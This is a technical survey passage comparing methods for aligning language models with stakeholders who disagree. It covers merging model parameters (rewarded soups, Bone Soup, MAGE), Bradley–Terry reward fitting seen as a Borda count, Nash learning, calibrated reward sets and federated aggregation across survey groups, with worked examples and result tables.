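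In this small network, averaging weakens what only one model learned and preserves what both learned. That helps when the shared second choice is good. But if C is the vague reply worth 0.4 to each stakeholder, the merged model gives it 51% of the time, compared with 23% under the geometric mean, and each stakeholder's expected reward falls from 0.477 to 0.449.

The distortion is small if the models' parameters are close, because a network's output is nearly linear in its parameters over short distances. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to stay close. Networks trained separately from scratch generally can't be averaged, because they may use different neurons for the same job, and averaging them would then mix unrelated parameters.

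Two models have linear mode connectivity if performance stays good all along the straight line between them. Rame and colleagues extended this idea to several rewards. Under their condition, a merged model must earn each stakeholder at least the weighted average of what the original models earn that stakeholder. Picking one of the original models at random, with the weights as probabilities, earns exactly that average in expectation, so the condition means that merging is no worse for anyone than picking at random. In the health assistant example, C is much better than a random pick, so a merged model could meet this condition and still be much worse than the best policy.

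Whether two models can be averaged also depends on details that don't show in their behavior. Shi and colleagues took one model trained for relevance and another trained for factuality, and reversed the signs of two matrices in each of the last two layers of one of them. The model multiplies these matrices together, so the reversals cancel and its answers don't change. Averaging its parameters with the other model's then gave noticeably worse results, while combining the two models' output probabilities worked as before. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, but a developer who downloads two models with different histories can't rule out similar mismatches.

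### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues introduced "rewarded soups", a method that interpolates the weights of models trained on different rewards. Their main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factuality. The researchers trained one copy of LLaMA on each reward and averaged the copies' parameters in various proportions. For comparison, they merged the rewards first, training a separate copy on each of several weighted averages of the two.

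To compare the two sets of models, they plotted each model's average rewards as a point and measured the area between each set's best points and an ideal point. This area is a version of hypervolume in which lower is better.

| Task | Merged parameters | Merged rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

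Merging rewards before training did about 8% better on news than merging parameters afterward. On Reddit posts, merging parameters did better by less than 1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The caption experiment used a different network and two standard measures of overlap with human-written captions.

Results on other tasks were also close. Merging parameters worked better for generating images to suit two models of aesthetic taste, and merging rewards worked slightly better for making a simulated humanoid walk both fast and cautiously. Neither method found a good compromise when a model had to locate small, medium and large objects in pictures. An equal average of the specialists for each size only recovered the starting model's performance, and training on the combined reward did no better.

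The practical advantage of rewarded soups is that they require fewer training runs, since merging rewards first takes a new run for each trade-off. Rame and colleagues averaged the reward across users whose preferred balance could lie anywhere between two rewards. They found that merging the rewards first took many more than two runs to match the result of merging two models each trained on one reward.

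A developer can also choose the trade-off after training by trying different shares on test prompts. Rame and colleagues argue that this is more transparent, because fixing the balance in advance leaves the decision to engineers who have to guess its effects. This is a good argument for showing people real replies before asking them to agree on a balance. Few patients could say whether safety should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but many could choose between two sets of answers about painkillers. However, they only get that choice if the developer invites them to make it.

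### The quadratic assumption

Rame and colleagues prove that merged models come close to the best possible ones, assuming that each reward is quadratic in the parameters. Each stakeholder's reward then has a single peak and falls with the square of the distance from it, possibly faster in some directions than in others. This is a reasonable approximation when all the models are close together, since most smooth functions look quadratic near a peak.

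In the simplest case, each reward falls equally fast in every direction from its peak, at a rate of k₁ for the first stakeholder and k₂ for the second. The best parameters for the weighted sum then lie on the straight line between the two peaks, so some interpolation reaches them. But the first model's share has to be w₁k₁ / (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂), not the first stakeholder's weight w₁. If the stakeholders have equal weights and the second reward falls four times as fast, the first model's share should be 20%, not 50%.

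If a reward falls faster in some directions than in others, the best point may not be on the line between the models. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters. The first reward peaks at (1, 1) and falls equally fast in both directions. The second peaks at (3, −1) and falls four times as fast along the second parameter as along the first.

| Model | Parameters | Equal-weight sum |
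|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the two specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best point between the specialists | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Equal average of models trained on 60/40 reward mixtures | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

The specialists' parameters show what each stakeholder likes best, but not how much each would mind moving away from it in a given direction. Similarly, the unpenalized policies in the three-option example did not show the value of C.

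Shi and colleagues prove that interpolation can also fail with the usual KL penalty. In their example, each of three stakeholders values a different reply at 1 and the other two at 0. The network has two layers, and each reply's score is again a product of parameters from both. Merging the three models with shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ therefore gives the replies scores of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². If the stakeholders' weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy's scores rise in steps of 1/3. To produce such scores, the shares would have to equal their square roots, which add up to at least 1.39. Since the shares must add up to 1, no interpolation produces the best policy.

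The loss in this example is modest. If the developer uses the stakeholders' weights as shares, the merged model gives the three replies about 27%, 30% and 42% of the time, while the best policy gives them 23%, 32% and 45%. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in large models or how big the loss is when they do.

### Parameters, outputs and rewards compared

Shi and colleagues also compared their method, which combines models' output probabilities, with merging parameters and merging rewards, using Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, combining outputs generally did best. On assistant replies, it beat averaging parameters for every pair of rewards among helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Merging rewards first balanced harmlessness with humor better than combining outputs did, but needed more training.

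With equal weights on all three rewards, combining outputs gave a weighted reward of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for averaging parameters. But averaging parameters did better for three of the ten sets of weights tested, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. In later tests on similar tasks, Xie and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally well, with each ahead on some tasks.

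The difference between combining models' outputs and averaging their parameters is clearer when a developer gives one model a negative weight, to move beyond the original models instead of between them. When Shi and colleagues did this to the safer model, combining outputs still produced fluent text, but averaging parameters with weights of 3 and −2 produced one word repeated over and over.

Combining outputs also works for models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a seven-billion-parameter coding model with two general models nearly twice as large. The coding model alone scored 41.7 on a programming test, and the combination scored 45.1 when the coding model had three-quarters of the weight. With equal weights, the combination scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone.

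### Training on mixed rewards

The 60/40 row in the two-parameter example comes from Xie and colleagues' proposed remedy, Bone Soup. They train one model for each objective, as in rewarded soups, but each model's reward also includes a smaller amount of every other objective. With two objectives, the main one gets 60%, 70% or 80% of the weight. They choose among these weights by running a fifth of the training with each.

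The user's weights on the objectives determine the proportions in which to merge the models. Suppose one model was trained on a 60/40 mixture of two rewards and the other on a 40/60 mixture. If the user gives the objectives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first model already matches them, so it gets a share of 1. If the user weights the objectives equally, each model gets a share of one half. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the shares are 2.5 and −1.5, which takes the merged model beyond both originals, where averaging parameters is less reliable.

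Xie and colleagues compared Bone Soup with rewarded soups on three question-answering trade-offs. They measured hypervolume, the area that the models cover above a poor reference point, so higher is better. Bone Soup raised hypervolume from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality against relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness against relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality against completeness.

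The same group extended the method in *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAGE, adds value models, which use an unfinished reply to predict the reward for the complete reply. As the merged language model writes, MAGE raises the probability of tokens that lead to higher predicted rewards. The experiments used Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters. The table shows results for the version of MAGE with a separate value model for each objective, and higher hypervolumes are again better.

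| Method | Helpful and humorous replies | Faithful and preferred summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged rewards | 8.39 | 2.03 | 5.84 |
| Combined outputs | 8.22 | 2.02 | 6.22 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.54 | 2.05 | 6.05 |
| Bone Soup | 9.46 | 2.56 | 6.87 |
| MAGE | 10.95 | 2.58 | 7.18 |

The first three methods scored close to each other on every trade-off. Bone Soup improved on rewarded soups by 11% to 25%, and MAGE improved further, especially on humor. On summaries, a method that trains one model to follow preference weights written in the prompt scored 2.65, slightly ahead of Bone Soup and MAGE. But it did much worse on the other two trade-offs and followed users' weights less reliably.

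With perfect training, no method could beat merging rewards first on the objective it optimizes, the weighted reward minus the penalty, so its low scores in the table do not show that it is inferior. One explanation for the scores is that merged rewards contributed only five or six points to each set of best results, while Bone Soup contributed ten. Covering the same range with fewer points leaves gaps, which lowers the hypervolume. That reduction reflects the effort of retraining for each trade-off more than the quality of each trained model.

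Hypervolume counts only reward, not the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a model can score higher by moving further from it. After merging its models, Bone Soup pushes the result further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. Some of its advantage may come from this step rather than from the mixed rewards.

There are still good reasons to think mixing rewards helps. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues prove that models trained on mixtures of two rewards merge into a better model than single-reward models do for at least the middle 71% of possible weights. The proof applies when both rewards are quadratic and each falls equally fast in all directions, but one falls faster than the other. It also assumes that the developer merges the single-reward models in proportion to the user's weights. Single-reward models can do better when the user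 weights one reward much more heavily, because the model trained on that reward is then already close to what the user wants.

Mixed rewards also made training more stable. When Xie and colleagues trained a model only for factuality, it moved away from the reference policy faster and hit the limit at which they stopped training. A model trained mainly for factuality but partly for other qualities kept improving for longer and ended up more factual. Similarly, in Rame and colleagues' image experiments, giving a second aesthetic model a 10% or 20% share raised the score on the first model's own reward. Reward models make mistakes, and a second reward can correct some of them. A policy trained only for one stakeholder may therefore not be the best policy even for that stakeholder.

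### Mixing the training data

The same approach can be applied to models that learn from example answers instead of rewards. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics examples and another on 10,000 coding examples. Increasing the coding model's share in the average improved coding but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from about 85% to below 50%. None of the averaged models came close to matching both the mathematics model at mathematics and the coding model at coding.

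Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models drifting too far apart in parameter space. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coding model had already lost much of its mathematical ability before the merge, scoring only about 54% on MATH-500 by itself. The result also depends on which models the developer merges. When the researchers added a third model, trained to follow instructions, and searched for the best share of each model, a plain average of the three scored 83.1%.

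A different failure occurred when a model trained to answer immediately was merged with one trained to write out long reasoning first. The merged model should have switched between the two styles on request, but it used whichever had the larger share in the merge, whatever the prompt asked for. A developer who wanted to give each group of patients the kind of answer it prefers would have the same problem if the merged model ignored which group was asking.

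Both problems largely disappeared when each model's training data contained 70% of its own kind of example and 30% of the other. The merged models did well at both mathematics and coding across a wide range of shares, and they kept short answers and long reasoning separate. This separation is not very surprising, because each model had seen both styles before the merge and could learn then when to use each.

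The complete method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats this process over several rounds:

1. Train one model for each objective. In the first round, each uses only its own data.
2. Merge the models in many different proportions and test the results.
3. Use the merged model with the best average score as the starting point for the next round.
4. For each objective, find the proportions that improve it most without harming the others, and use them to set the data mixture for that objective's next model.

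The fourth step relies on an earlier finding that merging models in certain proportions gives roughly the same result as training one model on data mixed in those proportions. Testing a merge takes far less computing power than a training run, so developers can use merged models to decide how to mix data even if they intend to train only one model in the end.

Kim and colleagues mainly compared their method with that approach, which uses merges to choose a mixture and then trains a single model on it. Their method had a higher average score with both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, and its biggest advantage was in following instructions. The gains on individual tests were often small. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 82.4% with their method and 80.4% with the single run. The corresponding scores for OLMo-7B on a coding test were 64.6% and 62.2%.

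They also applied the mixtures and shares they had found for Qwen3-4B to a much smaller model, without searching again.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge of single-skill models | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| Single run on an equal data mixture | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| Mixture-Trained Merging | 32.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |

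The new method had the highest average score but the lowest score in mathematics. The average weights all skills equally, so the method may not be the best choice if some skills matter more than others.

Mixture-Trained Merging used 70% to 75% as much training as the single-skill models, while the approach that searches with merges and then trains one model used twice as much as the single-skill models. An ordinary single training run on mixed data can also solve part of the problem. In the OLMo-7B test of answering styles, that kind of run also kept the two styles separate, but Mixture-Trained Merging gave shorter direct answers and was at least as accurate when asked to reason.

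### Skills, qualities and conflicting values

These experiments mostly test whether one model can do several things well. Someone who wants a model to write good code has no reason to object if it is also good at mathematics, so a merge that loses one skill is only a technical failure. But the two groups of patients disagree about whether the assistant should give the figures, and a single reply can't both give and withhold them, however much merging improves.

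Helpfulness and harmlessness come closer to a real conflict. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the model trained for helpfulness averaged 1.91 on helpfulness and −1.15 on harmlessness, while the model trained for harmlessness averaged −0.83 and 1.62, respectively. But these rewards measure two qualities of a reply, and a single user may want some of both, so they don't represent two groups of people who disagree about the right balance.

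Researchers also can't distinguish a compromise from a mixture of extremes using the usual measures, because they average each reward over many prompts before plotting a model's results. A health assistant that gives A half the time and B half the time gets the same averages as one that always gives a compromise worth 0.5 to both stakeholders. To distinguish the two assistants, researchers would also have to report how rewards vary across replies.

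Automatic judges produced almost all of these scores. The models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness in *Merge and Guide* agreed with human choices only about 73% of the time, and a training method can exploit their errors. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 judge some results, and their methods still beat rewarded soups, but they didn't ask human raters. Even if several automatic judges favor a merged model, that is weak evidence that the people on either side of a disagreement would accept it.

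The methods that did best in these comparisons merge partly before optimization and partly after it. Each model learns mainly from one objective but also from the others, and the developer averages the models later. This gives up some of the advantages of training separately. Adding a stakeholder to a rewarded soup takes one new training run, but adding one to Bone Soup means changing every model's reward and retraining them all. The developer also needs everyone's rewards before training begins and has to put them on a common scale before mixing them. If one stakeholder's rewards are five times too large, a mix meant to give that stakeholder 40% of the weight and another 60% will in effect give the first more than three times as much influence as the second.

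## Learning from people who disagree

The methods for merging models all start with a separate reward for each stakeholder, which most developers don't have. Developers usually have a large set of comparisons in which many annotators picked the better of two replies, often with no record of who picked what. Ordinary training fits one reward to the whole set, which merges the annotators' preferences before optimization. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls this an opaque or flawed way to combine preferences. Under ideal conditions, this training is equivalent to an old voting rule.

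### How a fitted reward counts votes

A developer samples pairs of replies from a starting model, fits a Bradley–Terry reward that predicts the annotators' choices between them, and then optimizes a policy for that reward. The developer merges the annotators' preferences when fitting the reward. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each reply any reward. Raising a reply's reward improves the fit if the reply wins more often than the rewards predict, and lowering it improves the fit if the reply wins less often. At the best fit, each reply's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative equals the share of such comparisons it wins, which is called its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so the rewards rank the replies in the same order as their Borda scores. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the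 underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

Suppose 100 patients compare the three painkiller replies, and C is the vague one. Sixty patients rank A first, C second and B last. The other forty dislike both figures and being sent away, so they rank C first, B second and A last. Everyone always picks the reply they prefer, and the developer tests every pair equally often.

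| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 100% | – | 70% | 1.55 |

C gets the highest reward, although 60% of the patients prefer A to C. The fitted rewards predict that C beats A 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. If the starting model gives the three replies equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.2, the trained model gives C 82% of the time and A 18%.

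C may well be the better reply if the sixty barely prefer A and the figures alarm the forty. The Borda count favors options that few people strongly object to, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. But the developer never chose between these views, and small technical decisions can reverse the result. For example, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. A wins both of its votes, so it would then come first.

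The result also depends on which replies the developer samples. C scores high because it easily beats B, which is nobody's favorite. If B makes up less than a fifth of the sampled replies, A overtakes C. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They estimated rewards for the answers and calculated what pairwise comparisons would produce. Changing how often each answer appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These are calculations from survey responses rather than tests of trained chatbots, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

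One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many near-duplicates in the sample. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a version that provably keeps the rewards stable when someone adds another paraphrase. The developer must still decide how to measure how similar two replies are.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If a Bradley–Terry fit can set each reply's reward independently, it at least respects unanimity. When everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply has a higher Borda score and so a higher reward. Real reward models can't set rewards independently, because they calculate every reply's reward from its features using the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

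To put numbers on their construction, suppose replies differ in detail and clarity. Three-quarters of the annotators value both, and value clarity four times as much as detail. The rest dislike detail and don't care about clarity. There are three main replies:

- The first scores 2 for detail and 1 for clarity.
- The second scores 1 for each.
- The third scores 0 for each.

Each reply also has a near-copy with 0.1 less detail, and the copy of the third reply is also 0.05 clearer. Every annotator prefers this copy to the original. Most lose 0.1 from the missing detail but gain 0.2 from the clarity, and the others prefer less detail.

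The best Bradley–Terry fit to all fifteen comparisons puts a weight of about 0.7 on detail and 0.1 on clarity, which gives the copy a lower reward than the original. The fit depends mostly on the large differences between the main replies, and detail alone accounts for most of those votes. The tiny difference between the third reply and its copy hardly affects the total error, even though everyone agrees about it. If the developer instead averaged the annotators' own weights, detail would get 0.5 and clarity 3, and the copy would rank higher. A reward fitted to people's pooled choices can therefore lose the Pareto property in Harsanyi's theorem, which a weighted sum of their real rewards keeps.

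The theorem covers nearly all convex ways of measuring the error, so switching to another standard one doesn't help. Ge and colleagues also show that no rule for such models can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which reply wins each majority vote. Their own rule imposes unanimity as an explicit constraint. They don't show that any deployed reward model fails this way, and developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work showed richer kinds of reward model can fail this way too, but how often this happens remains unknown.

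### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Even a perfect fit to unlimited data can favor the wrong reply, because comparisons contain little information about how much people care. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
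| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they pick the medium summary over each of the other two 50.3% of the time. Training on the pooled choices therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward.

A different population, in which everyone likes short and long summaries equally and medium ones better by 0.013, would produce the same percentages for all three pairs. For these people, the medium summary really is best. No number of anonymous comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two populations. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the chance of picking a reply depends continuously on the gap in reward. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues note one exception, when the chance rises linearly with the gap.

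The comparisons do carry some information about intensity, because people choose less consistently when they care little about the difference between two options. In the original example, if both stakeholders choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, C beats A and B 57% of the time when it is worth 0.8 to each stakeholder. When it is worth 0.4, it loses to both slightly more often than it wins. Pooled training therefore ranks C correctly in both cases. If the stakeholders always chose the option they preferred, every pair would split evenly whatever C was worth, and the comparisons would no longer carry this information.

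The survey reports bounds on how much welfare a developer can lose this way. Economists call this loss distortion. It is the best attainable average reward divided by the average reward of the chosen policy, in the worst population that fits the data. Each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how strongly a gap in reward affects choices. With η at 20, someone who gains 0.25 from a reply picks it 99.3% of the time, which makes their choices almost indistinguishable from those of someone who gains 1.

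When η is large, any rule that gets one comparison per annotator has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. For pooled Bradley–Terry training without a penalty, the worst case is at least about η and possibly as much as a constant multiple of η². If η is 20, even the best rule could achieve only about a tenth of the attainable welfare, and pooled training a twentieth or less. The bound gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because inconsistency in their choices is the only evidence of how much they care. These worst-case bounds don't predict the loss for an ordinary chatbot.

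### Optimizing against the comparisons directly

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the η/2 limit without fitting a reward function. It scores a policy by how often people would prefer its replies to another policy's, and searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, the developer trains the model against earlier versions of itself, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Like the voting methods for decision processes, the method compares whole policies, but it uses anonymous comparisons between replies.

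For a single question with a fixed list of replies and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, which voting theorists have long studied. In the example with 100 patients, this lottery always gives A, because 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C.

Sometimes no reply beats all the others. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z. X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majorities go in a circle. A single reward puts the options in one order, so it must go against at least one of these majorities. Ordinary training would rank Z first, as does the Borda count, which gives Z 25 points, Y 24 and X 20. Of two other well-known voting rules, one chooses X and the other Y. The maximal lottery chooses Y 64% of the time, X 27% and Z only 9%.

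The welfare guarantee doesn't protect minorities. The forty patients who dislike figures get A every time, whereas drawing a patient at random would give them C 40% of the time. The method also can't find a good compromise that the comparisons don't reveal. If the two stakeholders in the original example never hesitate, every pair splits evenly, and every lottery over A, B and C is maximal.

### Keeping several rewards

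Another approach is to keep the disagreement in the rewards and merge only when the system is in use. Halpern and colleagues (2025) fit a small set of weighted rewards. They call the set pairwise calibrated if it reproduces the annotators' disagreements. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one reply to another, rewards with a total weight of 70% should rank that reply higher. The developer then trains one policy per reward and can pick among the policies at random in proportion to the weights.

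Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a good approximation doesn't need many rewards. The number needed grows only in inverse proportion to the average squared error the developer will accept. The researchers build the set one reward at a time by fitting a reward, measuring where its predictions differ from the annotators' votes, fitting the next reward to those differences, and recalculating all the weights.

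They tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B on four datasets of between 3,217 and 263,256 comparisons. Human annotators supplied the judgments in three of them, and automatic scores supplied those in the largest. On all four, two to four rewards together matched the votes better than any single reward that always sides with one reply could. That is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because such a reward treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one. The researchers also checked that the rewards ranked sample replies differently, but they didn't train the policies or test a mixture of them on users.

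The rewards don't have to correspond to real groups of people. When every pair of replies in the original example splits evenly, all three of these sets match the votes perfectly:

| Two equally weighted rewards | What a draw between their policies gives |
|---|---|
| A, C, B and B, C, A | A or B |
| A, B, C and C, B, A | A or C |
| C, A, B and B, A, C | B or C |

Only the first set describes the actual stakeholders. A developer who has only the percentages can't know this, so the mixture could regularly give a reply that is nobody's favorite and never give a reply that some people like best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between pairs can't show how many people would put each reply first. To learn that, the developer has to ask people to choose from longer lists.

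### One reward per group

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting a reward for each group, averaging the rewards, and training a policy on the average. This merges the rewards before optimization, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and uses all the data. It takes more training and storage, and it requires enough comparisons from every group.

They argue that an average or another weighted sum is the only sensible way to merge rewards that come from comparisons alone. Rules such as the minimum and the product need a zero point for each group, which comparisons don't provide. Moving a group's zero point never changes which reply has the highest average.

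Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without learning separate rewards, if every type judges every pair and the developer discards the cases where they disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types pick one reply rather than all picking the other equal the exponential of the summed gaps in reward. This is the same arithmetic that made the geometric mean of policies equal to training on summed rewards. In the summary example, all three groups agree on short versus medium only 9% of the time, so the developer discards 91% of the data. When the groups do agree, they pick the short one 2.7 times as often as the medium one, which gives the correct ranking that the pooled votes miss. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, no direct training method of this kind can use the disagreements and still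 guarantee reaching the best policy.

They tested the idea by training Llama-3-8B on chatbot replies, with three invented types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward fitted to anonymous choices gave the same ordering as the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Using only unanimous choices raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly on the comparisons, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get enough unanimous choices, the researchers resampled the simulated users' answers until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

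Even if the developer knows only that the same person made two of the choices, they can estimate how much people's rewards vary and partly correct for it. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes models in which two comparisons per annotator reveal the whole distribution of voter types, if rewards depend on known features in a simple way. Asking people to pick the best of three replies can also supply the missing information, and recording how long they take to decide may too.

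| Method | When it merges | Annotator data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward | Before optimization, by pooling choices | Anonymous comparisons |
| Nash learning | Before optimization, by pooling choices | Anonymous comparisons |
| Calibrated set of rewards | After optimization, by drawing a policy | Several annotators per pair, but no identities |
| Separate rewards, then an average | Before optimization, by averaging rewards | Comparisons labeled by person or group |

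None of these methods can supply the views of people the developer never asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training can't correct unrepresentative feedback or recover options that nobody offered the annotators. A system can also score well on average while serving one group badly.

### Training on feedback from groups

Once a developer has separate rewards, an average isn't the only possible merge if the rewards have meaningful levels. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a family of rules controlled by a number α. The merged reward is

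(1/α) × log(average of exp(α × reward))

where the average runs over the stakeholders. As α approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average. Very negative values give the lowest reward, and very large ones the highest.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared such rules on international opinion surveys. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 2,554 questions and treated each country as a group. In one task the model estimated what share of a group would choose each answer, and in another it ranked the answers by popularity. The prompt never named a country, so one response had to serve them all. Each group's reward measured how close the response came to that group's own answers. These rewards share a scale from complete mismatch to perfect match, so comparing their levels across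 groups makes more sense than it would for Bradley–Terry rewards.

The researchers also tried an adaptive rule, which gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far and returns to a plain average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. On the ranking task, training with a score that counts correct positions and gives the top ones most credit produced these results:

| Merging rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
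|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average result, but the plain averaging rule had the best result for the worst-served country. When the model estimated percentages and the training reward measured the distance between distributions, the average, minimum and adaptive rules gave identical results to two decimal places.

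In *APPA*, a larger study by the same team (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), the adaptive rule had a clearer advantage. The study added Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-0.6B and a survey of Americans grouped by characteristics such as religion, income and party. Each cell below gives the average score over groups, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

| Task and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
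|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages by country, Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Percentages by country, Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Percentages by country, Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Rankings by US group, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Rankings by US group, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
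| Rankings by US group, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The adaptive rule did best on both measures for all three models when they estimated percentages by country. Results on the American surveys were more mixed. The minimum did best for the worst-served group in two of the three ranking tests, and when Qwen estimated percentages, it averaged 0.823 to the adaptive rule's 0.780.

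The largest gain for a worst-served group came when Gemma ranked answers by country. The worst-served country's score was 0.461 with the adaptive rule, 28% higher than the 0.359 with the average. The score was 0.434 before any training, so optimizing for the average left the worst-served country worse off than no training.

Training on the minimum didn't always give the highest minimum. One likely reason is that the rule takes the lowest reward on each question separately, while the final score averages each group's results over all questions before taking the lowest. A different group may be worst off on each question, and the rule then misses trades between questions that would help every group overall. The two groups of patients also missed such trades when they bargained over painkillers and infant doses one question at a time.

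These experiments test a narrow version of the problem, whether one set of predictions can suit several groups at once. A chatbot that badly predicts the answers of a country that differs from the others doesn't necessarily harm that country. The same automatic predictor of each group's survey answers produced both the rewards and the final scores, so the researchers never asked members of the groups whether they liked the trained models better.

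### The comparison still missing

Srewa and colleagues compared ways of merging rewards before training, but neither study included training a separate model for each group and then merging the models. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that directly compares merging before training with merging afterwards using feedback from real groups who disagree.

*FedRLHF* (2024) is the closest experiment. Five clients trained copies of a model to write reviews, each with its own invented balance between positive sentiment and fluent text. A server averaged the copies' parameters after each of five training rounds. The averaged model overtook a centrally trained one after about 1,500 samples. However, the experiment used a single random seed, and the repeated averaging kept the clients' models close together. Merging the models only after each group had finished training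 its own would be a harder test.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges perspectives after optimization, without training any group models. It has a language model generate several perspectives within each demographic group, then combines them into an estimate of the whole population's opinions. These estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real survey answers than those of an earlier system that also combines perspectives when in use. Weighting the groups equally worked better overall than weighting them unequally, partly because the groups with the largest weights also had the largest errors. This is a reason to be careful with weights whether merging happens before or after optimization, but it doesn't show which order is better.

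A direct test would run both orders on the same groups' comparisons with the same amount of computing power, and then ask members of each group to judge the replies. It would also need questions with a possible compromise that is nobody's favorite, because the two orders should differ most on those.
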